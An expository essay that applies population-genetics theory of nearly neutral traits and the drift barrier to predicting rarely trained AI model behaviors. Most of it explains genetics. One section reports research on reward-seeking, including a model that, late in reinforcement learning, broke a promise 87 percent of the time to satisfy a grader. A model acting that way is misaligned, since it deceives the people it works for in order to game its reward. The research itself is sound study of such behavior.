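# Nearly neutral traits, the drift barrier and rarely trained behaviors in AI models

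## Predicting behavior from what selection favors

In population genetics, a trait is nearly neutral when it affects survival and reproduction so little that its spread depends more on chance than on natural selection. Selection cannot perfect such a trait, and a biologist who explains it by its usefulness will often be wrong. Training an AI model also keeps behavior that scores well, and it is also partly random. Some of a model's behavior may be nearly neutral in a similar sense, because training seldom exercised it or barely rewarded it. If so, predictions based on what training favored will sometimes be wrong in the same way. Biologists developed the theory for genes and tested it on many species, but nobody seems to have applied it directly to the behavior of AI models, so the comparison combines results from two fields and relies partly on inference.

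Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and which Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, takes as his starting point. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Where all of this holds, variants that help their bearers to reproduce become more common. Fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce in a given environment, and the selection coefficient, *s*, measures how much fitter or less fit one variant is than another. If a fraction *p* of a population carries a variant with advantage *s*, selection changes that fraction in one generation by

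Δp = s·p(1 − p) / (1 + s·p).

With *p* at one half and an advantage of 1 percent, the share of carriers rises from 50 to about 50.25 percent. When *s* is zero, the formula gives no change. Real populations change anyway, because each generation is a finite sample of the genes in the one before. Biologists call this random change genetic drift. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, counts it as a force of evolution in its own right, along with mutation and recombination.

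### The organism as an agent

Selection tends to produce organisms that look purposeful, so biologists can predict what an organism will do by asking what it would do if it were trying to maximize its fitness. Arthur illustrates this with the standard argument about the ratio of males to females. When males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so a parent that wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have sons. Genes for producing sons spread, males become less scarce, and the advantage disappears. The same happens in reverse when females are scarce, so only an equal ratio is stable. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing how the species determines sex. We can call this kind of reasoning agential prediction, which means predicting what a system does by treating it as an agent pursuing the quantity that shaped it. For organisms, that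 quantity is fitness.

The philosopher Samir Okasha examined what justifies this in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha defends treating evolved organisms as agents but finds that treating natural selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. He also argues that no theorem shows that selection maximizes fitness in general, so the case for regarding a trait as an adaptation has to be empirical. Okasha defines an adaptation as a trait that confers a fitness advantage and evolved for that reason. A trait can be useful now but exist for some other reason, in which case it is not an adaptation.

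Okasha's main condition is unity of purpose. A single trait can have a function, as a cactus spine does, but only a whole organism can have a goal, and attributing a goal to it assumes that its traits evolved because they all contributed to its fitness. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives cases where this assumption fails. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm bearing a Y. This benefits the chromosome but harms the fly, which produces far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The ant gains nothing from this, but the fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

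Wilson objects that the condition, read strictly, would exclude nearly every organism, because some conflict among genes is common. Unity then has to be a matter of degree, and it becomes less clear when the condition rules out agential prediction. The objection seems right, and it shifts the question from whole organisms to particular traits. Okasha's examples all involve a conflict, in which something else benefits at the organism's expense. But his wording also covers a trait that drifted into place without benefiting anything, since its contribution to fitness is not why it evolved. This is the case that matters for nearly neutral traits.

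Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replied to Okasha that thinking of a trait as having an optimum is different from thinking that the trait is at its optimum. Biologists use the optimum to predict how traits vary between individuals or species, and then they test the predictions. This is a good defense of the method in biology, where a failed prediction does little harm and researchers can learn from it. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular AI model, who needs to know whether a specific disposition in that model is close to what the objective favors.

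Even when selection did shape a trait, predictions based on what selection favors can fail once circumstances change. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The animals respond mainly to light, but the benefit of moving probably comes from something that accompanies light, such as safety from predators. In a lake the two usually change together, but an experimenter with a lamp can change the light alone, and a prediction based on fitness would then get the plankton's depth wrong.

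### Traits that selection did not shape

The best-known attack on careless reasoning of this kind is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A spandrel is the tapering triangular space between two arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has spandrels. In St. Mark's in Venice, artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had designed the spaces for them. The tiny forelegs of *Tyrannosaurus* may be similar. The animal perhaps used them, but Gould and Lewontin thought they had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind limbs.

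Their complaint was mostly about standards of evidence. They criticized a study of mountain bluebirds in which David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their mates, but their aggression later declined. Barash argued that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might simply have learned that the dummy was not a real rival, and that presenting it for the first time after laying would have shown which explanation was right. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, they found no attacks on mates, and then proposed a new adaptive story to account for the difference.

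The alternatives that Gould and Lewontin listed included random fixation by drift, side effects of selection on other traits, and the existence of several equally good solutions to one problem. They did not deny that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. Kim cautions that explanations by historical accident are unfalsifiable too, since any feature can be attributed to earlier events. The claim that a trait drifted therefore needs evidence as much as the claim that it is useful. A theory of when chance should outweigh selection would help, and population geneticists have one in the drift barrier, the level of refinement beyond which further improvements are too small for selection to favor reliably.

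### How training shapes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human writing. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

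Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss L would rise with an increase in each parameter, and every parameter takes a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for all the parameters together and η for the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a small random sample, a batch. The gradient of a batch is only an estimate of the full one, and the random error in it is gradient noise.

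Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding model, the reward might be the number of tests the finished program passes plus a rating from a second network, as in the worked example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

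In both stages, the update depends only on what occurs in the batch or in the attempts, so training doesn't directly correct a behavior that never occurs there. That behavior may still change, because all of the model's behaviors depend on the same parameters.

### "It will do what training rewarded"

Agential prediction is easily extended to models by replacing fitness with reward or low loss. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives the main argument for expecting a capable model to pursue reward itself. If the model aims at anything else, it will sometimes receive less reward in training as a result, and each time the update will push it toward caring about reward. The argument's weak point, which he acknowledges, is that such occasions may never arise in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the more general point that when a model comes to pursue an objective of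 its own, that objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data, much as evolution "optimized" humans for leaving offspring and produced creatures that act from love and curiosity.

In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, what the grader rewards became a much better predictor of behavior as training went on, at least for one task. A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty. The copies were then given a task they could complete only by breaking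 a promise. At a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after the first set of documents and 9 percent after the second. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. A model may reason about graders when it works on code and follow quite different habits in ordinary conversation.

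Suppose a coding model has been trained by reinforcement learning on a great many bug fixes. It reads the failing test first, keeps its changes small and runs the tests again before it stops. Attempts without these habits scored lower, so anyone who asks what earns reward can predict the habits. Now suppose that, while fixing a fault in a billing program, the model finds a log showing that the company's backups have been failing for months. Its instructions do not mention backups, the tests will pass whatever it does about them, and nothing like this came up in training. It could report the problem, try to repair it, or carry on with the billing program. The model has some disposition here, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not they have arisen. But none of these courses earned more reward than the others, because the model never attempted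 any of them in training. One could argue that the model will report the failure because graders like thoroughness, or that it will not because digressions take time. Both explanations fit everything known about the training, which is the problem Gould and Lewontin complained of.

A disposition is unselected if the training objective did not determine the form it took. The model's behavior in such a case is not necessarily random or unpredictable. A disposition is random if it might have come out differently had the developers repeated the same training with other random choices, such as the order of the data. Whether it is predictable depends on who is predicting and what they know.

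A behavior can be predictable even if selection never favored it. The coding model began its reinforcement learning with tendencies from pretraining, and engineers who write about failed backups generally treat them as urgent. If the training were repeated many times, the model might report the failure every time, though no reward ever taught it to. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* cites this early immersion in human writing as a notable difference between AI training and natural selection. When chance did settle a disposition, a tester can still measure it by putting the finished model in the situation a hundred times and counting the results. Selection also doesn't make everything about a trait predictable. Gould and Lewontin describe land snails of the genus *Cerion* that evolved white, thick, squat shells on windy coasts, using all twelve combinations of growth patterns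 that can produce them. Selection explains why the shells are white, thick and squat, but the combination a given population has depends on its history.

Selection can shape a trait without favoring it directly. When experimenters selected mice for body size alone, brain size also changed, by about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent change in body size, according to a calculation by Russell Lande that Gould and Lewontin report. Similarly, how a model handles failing backups might follow from thoroughness that training rewarded elsewhere. "Effectively unselected" is therefore a better term than "unselected" for a disposition whose final form the objective did not determine, either directly or through correlated behaviors. There is no basis for agential prediction of such a disposition, but knowledge of the pretrained model or a direct test may still predict it well.

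The size of this class of dispositions depends on how weak a reward has to be before chance outweighs it. For genes, the theory that answers this question is about populations. Training adjusts one set of parameters rather than a breeding population, so it has no obvious counterpart to population size or to variants that leave more or fewer copies of themselves. Applying the theory to training therefore needs a mathematical justification, which can require modifying the training algorithm. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves that gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution once random noise of a specific form is added.

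## The theory of nearly neutral traits and the drift barrier

The theory of when chance outweighs selection began with a puzzle about proteins. By the 1960s, biologists could compare the same protein in different mammals and count how many of its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, had changed since the animals' last common ancestor. Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, averaged such counts for three proteins and arrived at one change per 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. A chain of that length is encoded by 300 DNA letters, and one set of a mammal's chromosomes has roughly four billion. If the other letters change at a similar pace, a new letter replaces an old one throughout the species about every two years.

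Selection apparently could not work that fast. J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that it could produce about one replacement every 300 generations. A variant spreads by selection only if individuals without it die early or leave fewer offspring, and a species can survive only so many of these losses at once. Kimura concluded that most of the mutations behind the replacements must be almost neutral and had spread by chance. His extrapolation from three proteins to a whole genome was bold, but his argument gave genetic drift a large role at a time when, as he complained, biologists tended to think most species were too numerous for it to matter.

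### Genetic drift and effective population size

Chance affects a variant most when it is rare. Suppose one member of a population of N carries a new mutation, and the next generation consists of N random draws from the parents' genes. Each draw misses the mutation with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37 percent for any large N. An advantage of 10 percent lowers this only to 33 percent, according to the textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), and mutations in nature typically confer far smaller advantages. Most new mutations, including most beneficial ones, therefore disappear early.

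For a common variant, drift resembles the way a series of coin tosses departs from exactly half heads. If a fraction *p* of the population carries the variant, the random change in one generation has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With *p* at one half and N at 10,000, the share of carriers typically moves up or down by half a percentage point. A 1 percent advantage moves it by only a quarter of a point, so chance has the larger effect in any one generation. But selection moves the share in the same direction every generation, while random changes partly cancel, so after 100 generations selection has moved it by more than 20 points and drift by about 5.

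Drift alone takes on the order of N generations to carry a common variant to loss or to fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. Selection has about that long to affect the outcome, so it matters if *s* multiplied by N is well above one and hardly matters if the product is well below one. This is why an effect smaller than about 1/N counts as nearly neutral.

For real populations, the N in this rule is the effective population size, *Ne*, which is the size of an idealized population with as much drift as the real one. *Ne* can be far smaller than the number of individuals because some parents leave many more offspring than others, the sexes may be unequal in number, and populations sometimes crash, all of which increase drift. *The Population-Genetic Environment* estimates that an average bacterial species has about 10²¹ members, yet no species appears to have an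 *Ne* above 10⁹, and in some vertebrates it is only about 10,000.

In large populations, the gap exists mainly because genes sit together on chromosomes. A useful mutation may arise beside several harmful ones and vanish with them. A very useful one may carry mildly harmful neighbors to fixation, which biologists call hitchhiking. A larger population doesn't remove this randomness. For single-celled species, *The Population-Genetic Environment* gives a rough rule that a tenfold increase in the actual population only doubles *Ne*.

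### The chance that a mutation spreads

Animals and plants mostly carry two copies of each gene. If one copy of a variant raises fitness by *s* and two copies raise it by 2*s*, a variant that makes up a fraction *p* of all copies eventually reaches fixation with probability

(1 − e^(−S·p)) / (1 − e^(−S)), where S = 4·Ne·s.

Gustave Malécot and Kimura worked this out in the 1950s. A new mutation is one copy among 2N, and if it is neutral, its chance of fixation is simply 1/(2N). Dividing the formula by that chance shows how much selection matters. For mutations of small effect, the ratio is

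S / (1 − e^(−S)).

S measures the strength of selection relative to drift. The following table gives the ratio for a population with an *Ne* of 10,000. A ratio of 1 means the mutation does exactly as well as a neutral one.

| Size of effect (*s*) | S | Ratio if beneficial | Ratio if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 40 | practically 0 |

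In the top row, selection has little effect on which mutations reach fixation. If equal numbers of beneficial and harmful mutations arose, about 40 percent of those that reached fixation would be harmful. In the bottom row, selection removes practically every harmful mutation, but a beneficial mutation still usually fails to fix. If the population's actual size is 10,000, a neutral mutation fixes once in 20,000 cases. The beneficial mutation is 40 times as likely to fix, but that is still only once in 500. Nearly all of the risk of loss comes while the mutation is rare. Once it makes up a tenth of all copies, the full formula gives it a 98 percent chance of fixing.

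### Slightly harmful mutations

Kimura already wrote of "nearly neutral" mutations in 1968, but the neutral theory that grew out of his work mostly treated mutations as either neutral or so harmful that selection would quickly remove them. In 1973, his collaborator Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations. She examined how drift and weak selection interact (Sridhar, 2020, *Revisiting Ohta 1973*).

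Ohta's extension of the neutral theory made population size important. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 part in 10,000 fixes 0.81 times as often as a neutral mutation when the effective population size (*Ne*) is 1,000, 0.07 times as often when *Ne* is 10,000, and practically never when *Ne* is 100,000. The same mutation can therefore be nearly neutral in a species with a small *Ne* and strongly selected against in a species with a large one.

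The nearly neutral theory helped to explain why the rate at which proteins change per year depends rather little on a species' generation time. In a population of N, about 2Nu neutral mutations arise at a given position each generation, where u is the mutation rate, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. The population size cancels, so neutral changes accumulate at the rate u per generation, and species with long generations should then evolve more slowly per year. Ohta proposed that these species also tend to have small populations, in which more slightly harmful mutations reach fixation, and that this makes up for the smaller number of generations.

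### The drift barrier

Kimura and Ohta studied which mutations spread, and Michael Lynch asked how good a trait can become as a result. In *Evolution of the mutation rate* (2010), Lynch proposed that selection can improve a trait only until the advantage of the next improvement is smaller than the power of drift. This is called the drift-barrier hypothesis, and the barrier may lie far short of any physical limit. Lynch applied the hypothesis to the accuracy with which cells copy DNA, but he presented the limit as one that holds for any trait.

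DNA copying shows how the barrier arises. Let U be the number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation. In an asexual population, a variant that reduces U by a tenth has a selective advantage of about 0.1·U. When U is 0.1, the advantage is 1 percent, and selection favors the variant strongly. But each such variant that spreads lowers U, so the next reduction of a tenth brings a smaller advantage. If *Ne* is one million, the advantage falls to 1/*Ne* when U reaches 0.00001. Copying still produces errors at that point, but whether a slightly more accurate variant spreads depends largely on chance.

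Mutations that make copying slightly less accurate have also become nearly neutral, so selection no longer removes them reliably. They usually arise more often than improvements, since a random change to a well-tuned mechanism is more likely to damage it. The trait therefore stops improving when slightly harmful mutations reach fixation as often as improvements do. If harmful mutations are far more common than improvements, the trait stops somewhat short of the point where the gain from an improvement equals 1/Ne.

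Sexual reproduction makes the drift barrier to lower mutation rates harder to overcome. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' chromosomes, so a variant that prevents mutations is soon separated from the genes it has protected, typically after two generations. It therefore gains little advantage from having protected them. Lynch estimated that in multicellular species, selection would promote such a variant only if it cut the rate of harmful mutation by much more than 1 percent, and perhaps by about 10 percent.

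The strength of selection on a trait also depends on how often the organism uses it. Cells have several enzymes for copying DNA, and some copy only short stretches on rare occasions, for example to get past damage. *The Population-Genetic Environment* argues that selection for accuracy in such an enzyme should be proportional to the amount of DNA it copies. If a rarely used enzyme copies a thousandth as much DNA as the main one, an improvement in accuracy that would have an advantage of 1 in 100,000 in the main enzyme would have an advantage of only 1 in 100 million in the rare one. Few species have an *Ne* large enough for selection to promote such a small advantage.

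The rarely used enzyme can still be important, since a cell with damaged DNA may die without it. Selection can then preserve the enzyme's basic function, because losing it altogether is harmful, but leave its accuracy poor, because each small gain in accuracy improves fitness so little. This dependence on use is the part of the theory with the most obvious counterpart in training, where some behaviors come up very rarely.

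### What decides when selection does not

When selection is too weak to decide, a trait would be equally likely to take any form only if mutation produced every form equally often. Imagine one position in the genome with a better and a worse state, and suppose that mutation turns the better state into the worse ten times as often as the reverse. A lineage will spend a long time with one state fixed, then switch, and much later perhaps switch back. In the long run, the switches in the two directions balance:

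time in worse state × mutation rate to better × chance that an improvement fixes
= time in better state × mutation rate to worse × chance that a harmful change fixes.

The ratio between the two chances of fixation is always e^S. In the table, for instance, 1.21 divided by 0.81 is about 1.49, which is e^0.4. Rearranging the balance gives the long-run share of the better state as

1 / (1 + 10·e^(−S)).

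This is a special case of a formula in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a later chapter of the same textbook. The better state has a share of 9 percent with no selection, 13 percent when S is 0.4, and 85 percent when S is 4. S has to reach about 2.3 for the better state to be as common as the worse one. If mutation had no bias, the shares at S values of 0, 0.4 and 4 would be 50, 60 and 98 percent.

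At an S of 0.4, about 87 percent of lineages would be in the state that mutation favors rather than the one that selection favors. Mutation bias largely determines the outcome here, so it predicts a lineage's state much better than fitness does.

Knowing a lineage's history may be even more useful, because the formula describes the very long run, which can be extremely long at a nearly neutral position. Such a position changes at about the mutation rate. If that rate is 1 in 100 million per generation, roughly that of some mammals, the position changes about once in 100 million generations. Over shorter periods, the best prediction is usually that the position is still in its ancestral state. The ratio of the two mutation rates determines where the trait tends to end up, and the higher both rates are, the sooner the ancestral state stops being a good predictor.

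The calculation also assumes that new mutations are rare enough for the population to have one state fixed most of the time. In practice, *Ne* times the mutation rate must be below about 0.01. At higher rates, both states are usually present, and the better one is less common on average than the formula implies.

Comparing lineages that began alike is an unreliable way to recognize an unselected trait. Lineages may be similar without selection because they share a mutation bias or have not had time to change, and weak selection can make them differ more than drift alone would. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* considers two populations in which a variant starts at a frequency of 25 percent. Under drift alone, they end up with different variants fixed in 37.5 percent of cases. If selection slightly favors the variant, with *Ne* multiplied by *s* equal to 0.5, its chance of fixation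 rises from 25 to about 46 percent. The populations then differ in nearly 50 percent of cases, because the odds of fixation are closer to even. Distinguishing weak selection from none would require comparing how often each variant becomes fixed across many populations with what drift alone would produce.

### Traits that depend on many small effects

Most traits depend on many genes, and selection on a trait as a whole can be strong even when selection on each contributing position is weak. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* summarizes simulations of this that Lynch published in 2020. He modeled traits that depend on 10,000, 100,000 or a million positions, each with a better and a worse state. Every position in the worse state lowers fitness by the same proportion, one divided by the number of positions. The trait's total effect on fitness is therefore about the same in each case,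 but each position contributes less when there are more of them.

With 100,000 positions, an individual in the worst possible state at all of them has about 37 percent of the maximum fitness, so the trait clearly matters. But a mutation changes one position at a time, and each change alters fitness by only 1 part in 100,000. If *Ne* is 10,000 and each individual carries one set of genes, S equals 2·Ne·s, or 0.2. With the same tenfold mutation bias as before, and every position evolving independently, about 11 percent of positions would be in the better state, barely more than the 9 percent expected with no selection. Average fitness would be around 41 percent of the maximum. If the whole effect instead depended on a single position, selection would keep that position in the better state almost all the time.

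An individual with half of its positions in the better state would easily outcompete the others in such a population, but none is ever born. Selection can act only on differences between individuals that exist, and these differ at only a few positions. The importance of a trait is therefore a poor guide to how well selection has refined it, which depends on how much the next available change would improve fitness.

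With a larger effective population size (*Ne*), more positions are in the better state. In the same example, 85 percent would be in that state with an *Ne* of 200,000, and nearly all would be with an *Ne* of a million. The trait levels off because, as more positions reach the better state, fewer remain for mutation to improve and more can be damaged. Shrinking gains can't be the cause, since each improvement in this model raises fitness by the same proportion however good the trait already is.

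Physical linkage between positions makes the change with population size more gradual. If the better state at each position has an advantage of 1 in 100,000 and the positions evolve independently, nearly all are in the better state once the population exceeds 500,000. In Lynch's simulations with complete linkage, the great majority were still in the worse state at that size. Devi, Speyer and Lynch (2022), in *The Divergence of Mean Phenotypes Under Persistent Directional Selection*, found that without linkage, most of the shift from the neutral level to a highly refined trait takes place over about a tenfold range of population sizes. Linkage spreads the shift over several orders of magnitude because a slight improvement has little chance of spreading if it arises next to a seriously harmful mutation, and large populations contain many mutations at once.

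Devi and colleagues also extended the model to positions with effects of different sizes, which is more realistic. Selection can then determine the positions with large effects while mutation bias determines those with small ones. The resulting trait may look well designed overall but arbitrary in its details. This fits an observation in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* that selection often brings traits close to an optimum, even if the most common form is not the optimal one.

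Mutation can pull a trait off its optimum even when it doesn't favor the worse state at any position. If a trait has four positions, only one combination has all four in the better state, but six have exactly two. Because there are more intermediate combinations, random changes tend to move the trait away from the extremes. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of positions. With 100 positions, only one combination is perfect, but about 10²⁹ have exactly half in the better state.

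For many traits, such as body size, the optimum lies between the extremes. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, modeled this case with a bell-shaped fitness curve, which is almost flat near its top. An individual *d* steps from the optimum loses about s·d² in fitness, where *s* is now the loss at one step. Moving from ten steps away to nine gains 19*s*, but the last step gains only *s*. If *s* is one in a million and *Ne* is 100,000, moving one step closer gains less than 1/Ne once the trait is within about five steps of the optimum.

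Lynch and Menor found that the long-run average of the trait is approximately a compromise between the optimum and the average that mutation alone would produce:

average = (κ·optimum + neutral average) / (κ + 1).

The weight κ is the variation among populations that mutation and drift would produce without selection, divided by the variation that selection would allow. Suppose a trait depends on 100 positions, the optimum is to have 50 of them in one state, and the tenfold mutation bias alone would leave only 9 in that state. With κ equal to 1, the average is about 30. With κ equal to 9, it is about 46, so even fairly effective selection leaves the trait short of its optimum. The average equals the optimum only if mutation alone would also lead there. Otherwise, a biologist who inferred the optimum from the trait's average would attribute part of the effect of mutation bias to selection.

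How much this matters in nature depends on how many mutations are nearly neutral in some species but not in others. Studies of multicellular species commonly suggest that 10 to 50 percent of mutations reduce fitness by less than 1 part in 100,000, according to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*. The number with much smaller effects is uncertain, because such effects are too small to measure directly.

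If enough traits are nearly neutral, then among species under identical selection, those with larger effective populations should have more refined traits. Lynch and Menor point out that this complicates comparisons between large and small animals. Large species tend to have small populations, so a difference that looks like an adaptation to body size could be partly due to drift. Mutation rates are the best-studied test of the drift-barrier hypothesis. However, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* describes it as unclear whether drift explains the differences among mammals, and *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* reports rates well above the estimated barrier in every species examined.

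## Evidence from species for a limit to what selection can refine

Mutation rates are a good test of the drift barrier because every cell has to copy its DNA, and selection should push the rate down in every species. Physics presumably limits how accurate copying can be, but that limit should be about the same for a microbe as for a mammal. Yet humans acquire about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per DNA letter per generation, about 1,600 times as many as the single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila* (7.6 × 10⁻¹²), according to *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, a review by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues.

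### Mutation rates and population size

Biologists measure such low rates by starting many lines from genetically identical ancestors and letting only one individual, or one pair of siblings, reproduce in each round. Drift is then so strong that nearly all mutations accumulate as if neutral, except those that kill or sterilize. After many generations, they sequence the genomes and count the differences. For species that breed too slowly for this, they compare the genomes of parents and their offspring.

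*Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (Sung and colleagues, 2012) reported that mutation rates fall as *Ne* rises, and also as the amount of coding DNA rises. *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) assembled data on 35 species, and the table gives the results. Its third column converts the slope of each fitted line (on logarithmic scales) into the effect of a tenfold larger *Ne*. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

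| Species compared | Slope | Fall in rate if *Ne* is 10 times larger | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, rate per letter | −0.76 | 5.8-fold | 86% |
| Single-celled eukaryotes, rate per letter | −0.70 | 5.0-fold | 69% |
| Multicellular eukaryotes, rate per letter | −0.33 | 2.1-fold | 44% |
| All groups, total rate in coding DNA | −0.74 | 5.5-fold | 86% |

The last row is the most relevant to the theory, because selection on copying accuracy depends on the harm done across the whole genome. Per letter of DNA, bacteria have mutation rates 5 to 20 times higher than single-celled eukaryotes with the same *Ne*. But bacteria also have less DNA to damage, and when Lynch and colleagues accounted for this, all three groups fell along one line. Its slope was shallower than the theory's prediction of about −1. Part of the gap probably comes from counting only coding DNA. In humans,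 selection acts on nearly six times that much DNA, so the true harmful mutation rate in species like ours, with small populations, is higher than the plotted one.

A more serious worry is that the two quantities on the graph are not independent. Biologists cannot observe *Ne* directly, so they measure how much individuals differ at positions assumed to be neutral. In species with two copies of each gene, this difference should equal 4·*Ne*·u, where u is the mutation rate, so dividing it by 4u gives *Ne*. Human differences of about 0.001 give an *Ne* of roughly 21,000. Overestimating u makes *Ne* too small, so errors in u would produce a negative relationship even if none existed. Lynch and colleagues reply that the errors are far too small to produce the pattern, since estimates of the human rate range only from 1.1 to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The relationship also holds for small insertions and deletions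 of DNA, whose rate is not used to calculate *Ne*. This seems a sufficient answer for differences of a hundredfold or more.

The relationship is less clear among more closely related species. Lafond and colleagues describe a comparison of 55 vertebrate species in which the mutation rate again fell as *Ne* rose, even after allowing for shared ancestry. But vertebrates with small populations also tend to have long generations. When Weinstein and Roy (2026) statistically separated the effects of *Ne* and generation time, generation time affected both *Ne* and the mutation rate, and *Ne* had no independent effect on the mutation rate.

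Long generation times could mask the drift barrier as well as mimic it. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) points out that animals' mutation rates per generation stay within about a tenfold range, although their generation times differ a thousandfold. It describes a possible reason, proposed by Zhu and colleagues. If a gene variant adds a fixed number of mutations per year, each offspring in a species with a 20-year generation time inherits 20 times as many of them as in a species that breeds yearly, so selection against the variant is 20 times stronger. If the long-lived species also has a twentieth of the *Ne*, the two differences cancel and selection is equally effective in both. The vertebrate data therefore neither strongly support nor refute the drift-barrier hypothesis.

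### The cost of accuracy, and other traits

Species might also stop short of perfect copying because proofreading takes energy and time, and beyond some point that burden could outweigh the benefit. Lynch and colleagues doubt that the burden is large. Copying the whole genome generally takes less than 1 percent of a cell's energy, and proofreading accounts for only a small part of that. Bacteria with larger genomes don't divide more slowly either. According to Lafond and colleagues, the only well-supported examples of such a burden come from viruses that store their genes as RNA, such as HIV, in which more accurate versions of the copying enzyme work more slowly.

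Improvements in accuracy are available. In one yeast experiment that Lafond and colleagues cite, deleting a single gene cut the mutation rate by 42 percent. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria that had lost one of their main repair systems evolved lower mutation rates by other routes. Populations of *Escherichia coli* are so large that selection should already have fixed any easy improvement, yet deleting the gene *nudJ* lowers the bacterium's mutation rate. This improvement does have a drawback, as *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports that the altered bacteria could not sustain as large a population in crowded conditions. Comparisons between species can't rule out such drawbacks in general, because, as Lafond and colleagues note, a drawback of accuracy could replace mutation bias as the upward pressure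 on the mutation rate and lead to similar predictions.

Some biologists have suggested instead that selection keeps mutation rates high enough for species to adapt. That idea is harder to reconcile with the data, because the best rate for a large animal would have to be nearly a thousand times the best rate for most microbes.

Other traits fit the drift barrier less well. Cells copy DNA into RNA before making proteins, and they make far more errors in this step than in copying DNA for their offspring. This makes sense because a faulty RNA molecule soon breaks down, while a mutation can be inherited indefinitely. But if drift limited accuracy here too, species with large populations should make noticeably fewer errors. Li, Baehr and colleagues (2025), in *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, found only a fivefold range from bacteria to humans, and no clear difference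 between major groups. Their model combining cell biology with drift explained just 20 percent of the variation. Genome size also fits poorly. If selection against useless DNA is weak, small populations should accumulate more of it, but Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy (2021), in *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes*, found no such pattern in mammals.

### Why small populations do not simply decay

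Many small populations avoid extinction even though slightly harmful mutations can keep reaching fixation and lowering their fitness. One reason is that a single large improvement can make up for many small losses. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017) describes this as a balance that halts the decline, and investigates whether small populations can also evolve to lose less fitness in the first place.

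They first considered a population that can improve in two ways. One large mutation leads to a good design. A series of *n* small mutations leads to a slightly better one, whose fitness is higher by ε. A large population ends up with the better design, but a small one cannot keep it, because the small steps that built it are nearly neutral and drift undoes them. The model gives the population size at which the outcome changes as

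N = 1 + (n − 1)·ln(1/κ) / (2ε),

where κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With κ at 0.01, ε at 1 percent and two small steps, the critical size is about 230. With five steps it is about 920. A design that depends on many small refinements therefore needs a larger population to maintain it.

LaBar and Adami then ran an experiment with Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. The large populations produced fitter but more fragile programs. In a typical program from a large population, 31 percent of possible single mutations reduced fitness by less than 5 percent, compared with 11 percent in a program from a small one. The researchers then put every program into new populations of 50 for a thousand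 generations. Programs from large populations typically lost 6 percent of their fitness, compared with 1 percent for those from small ones.

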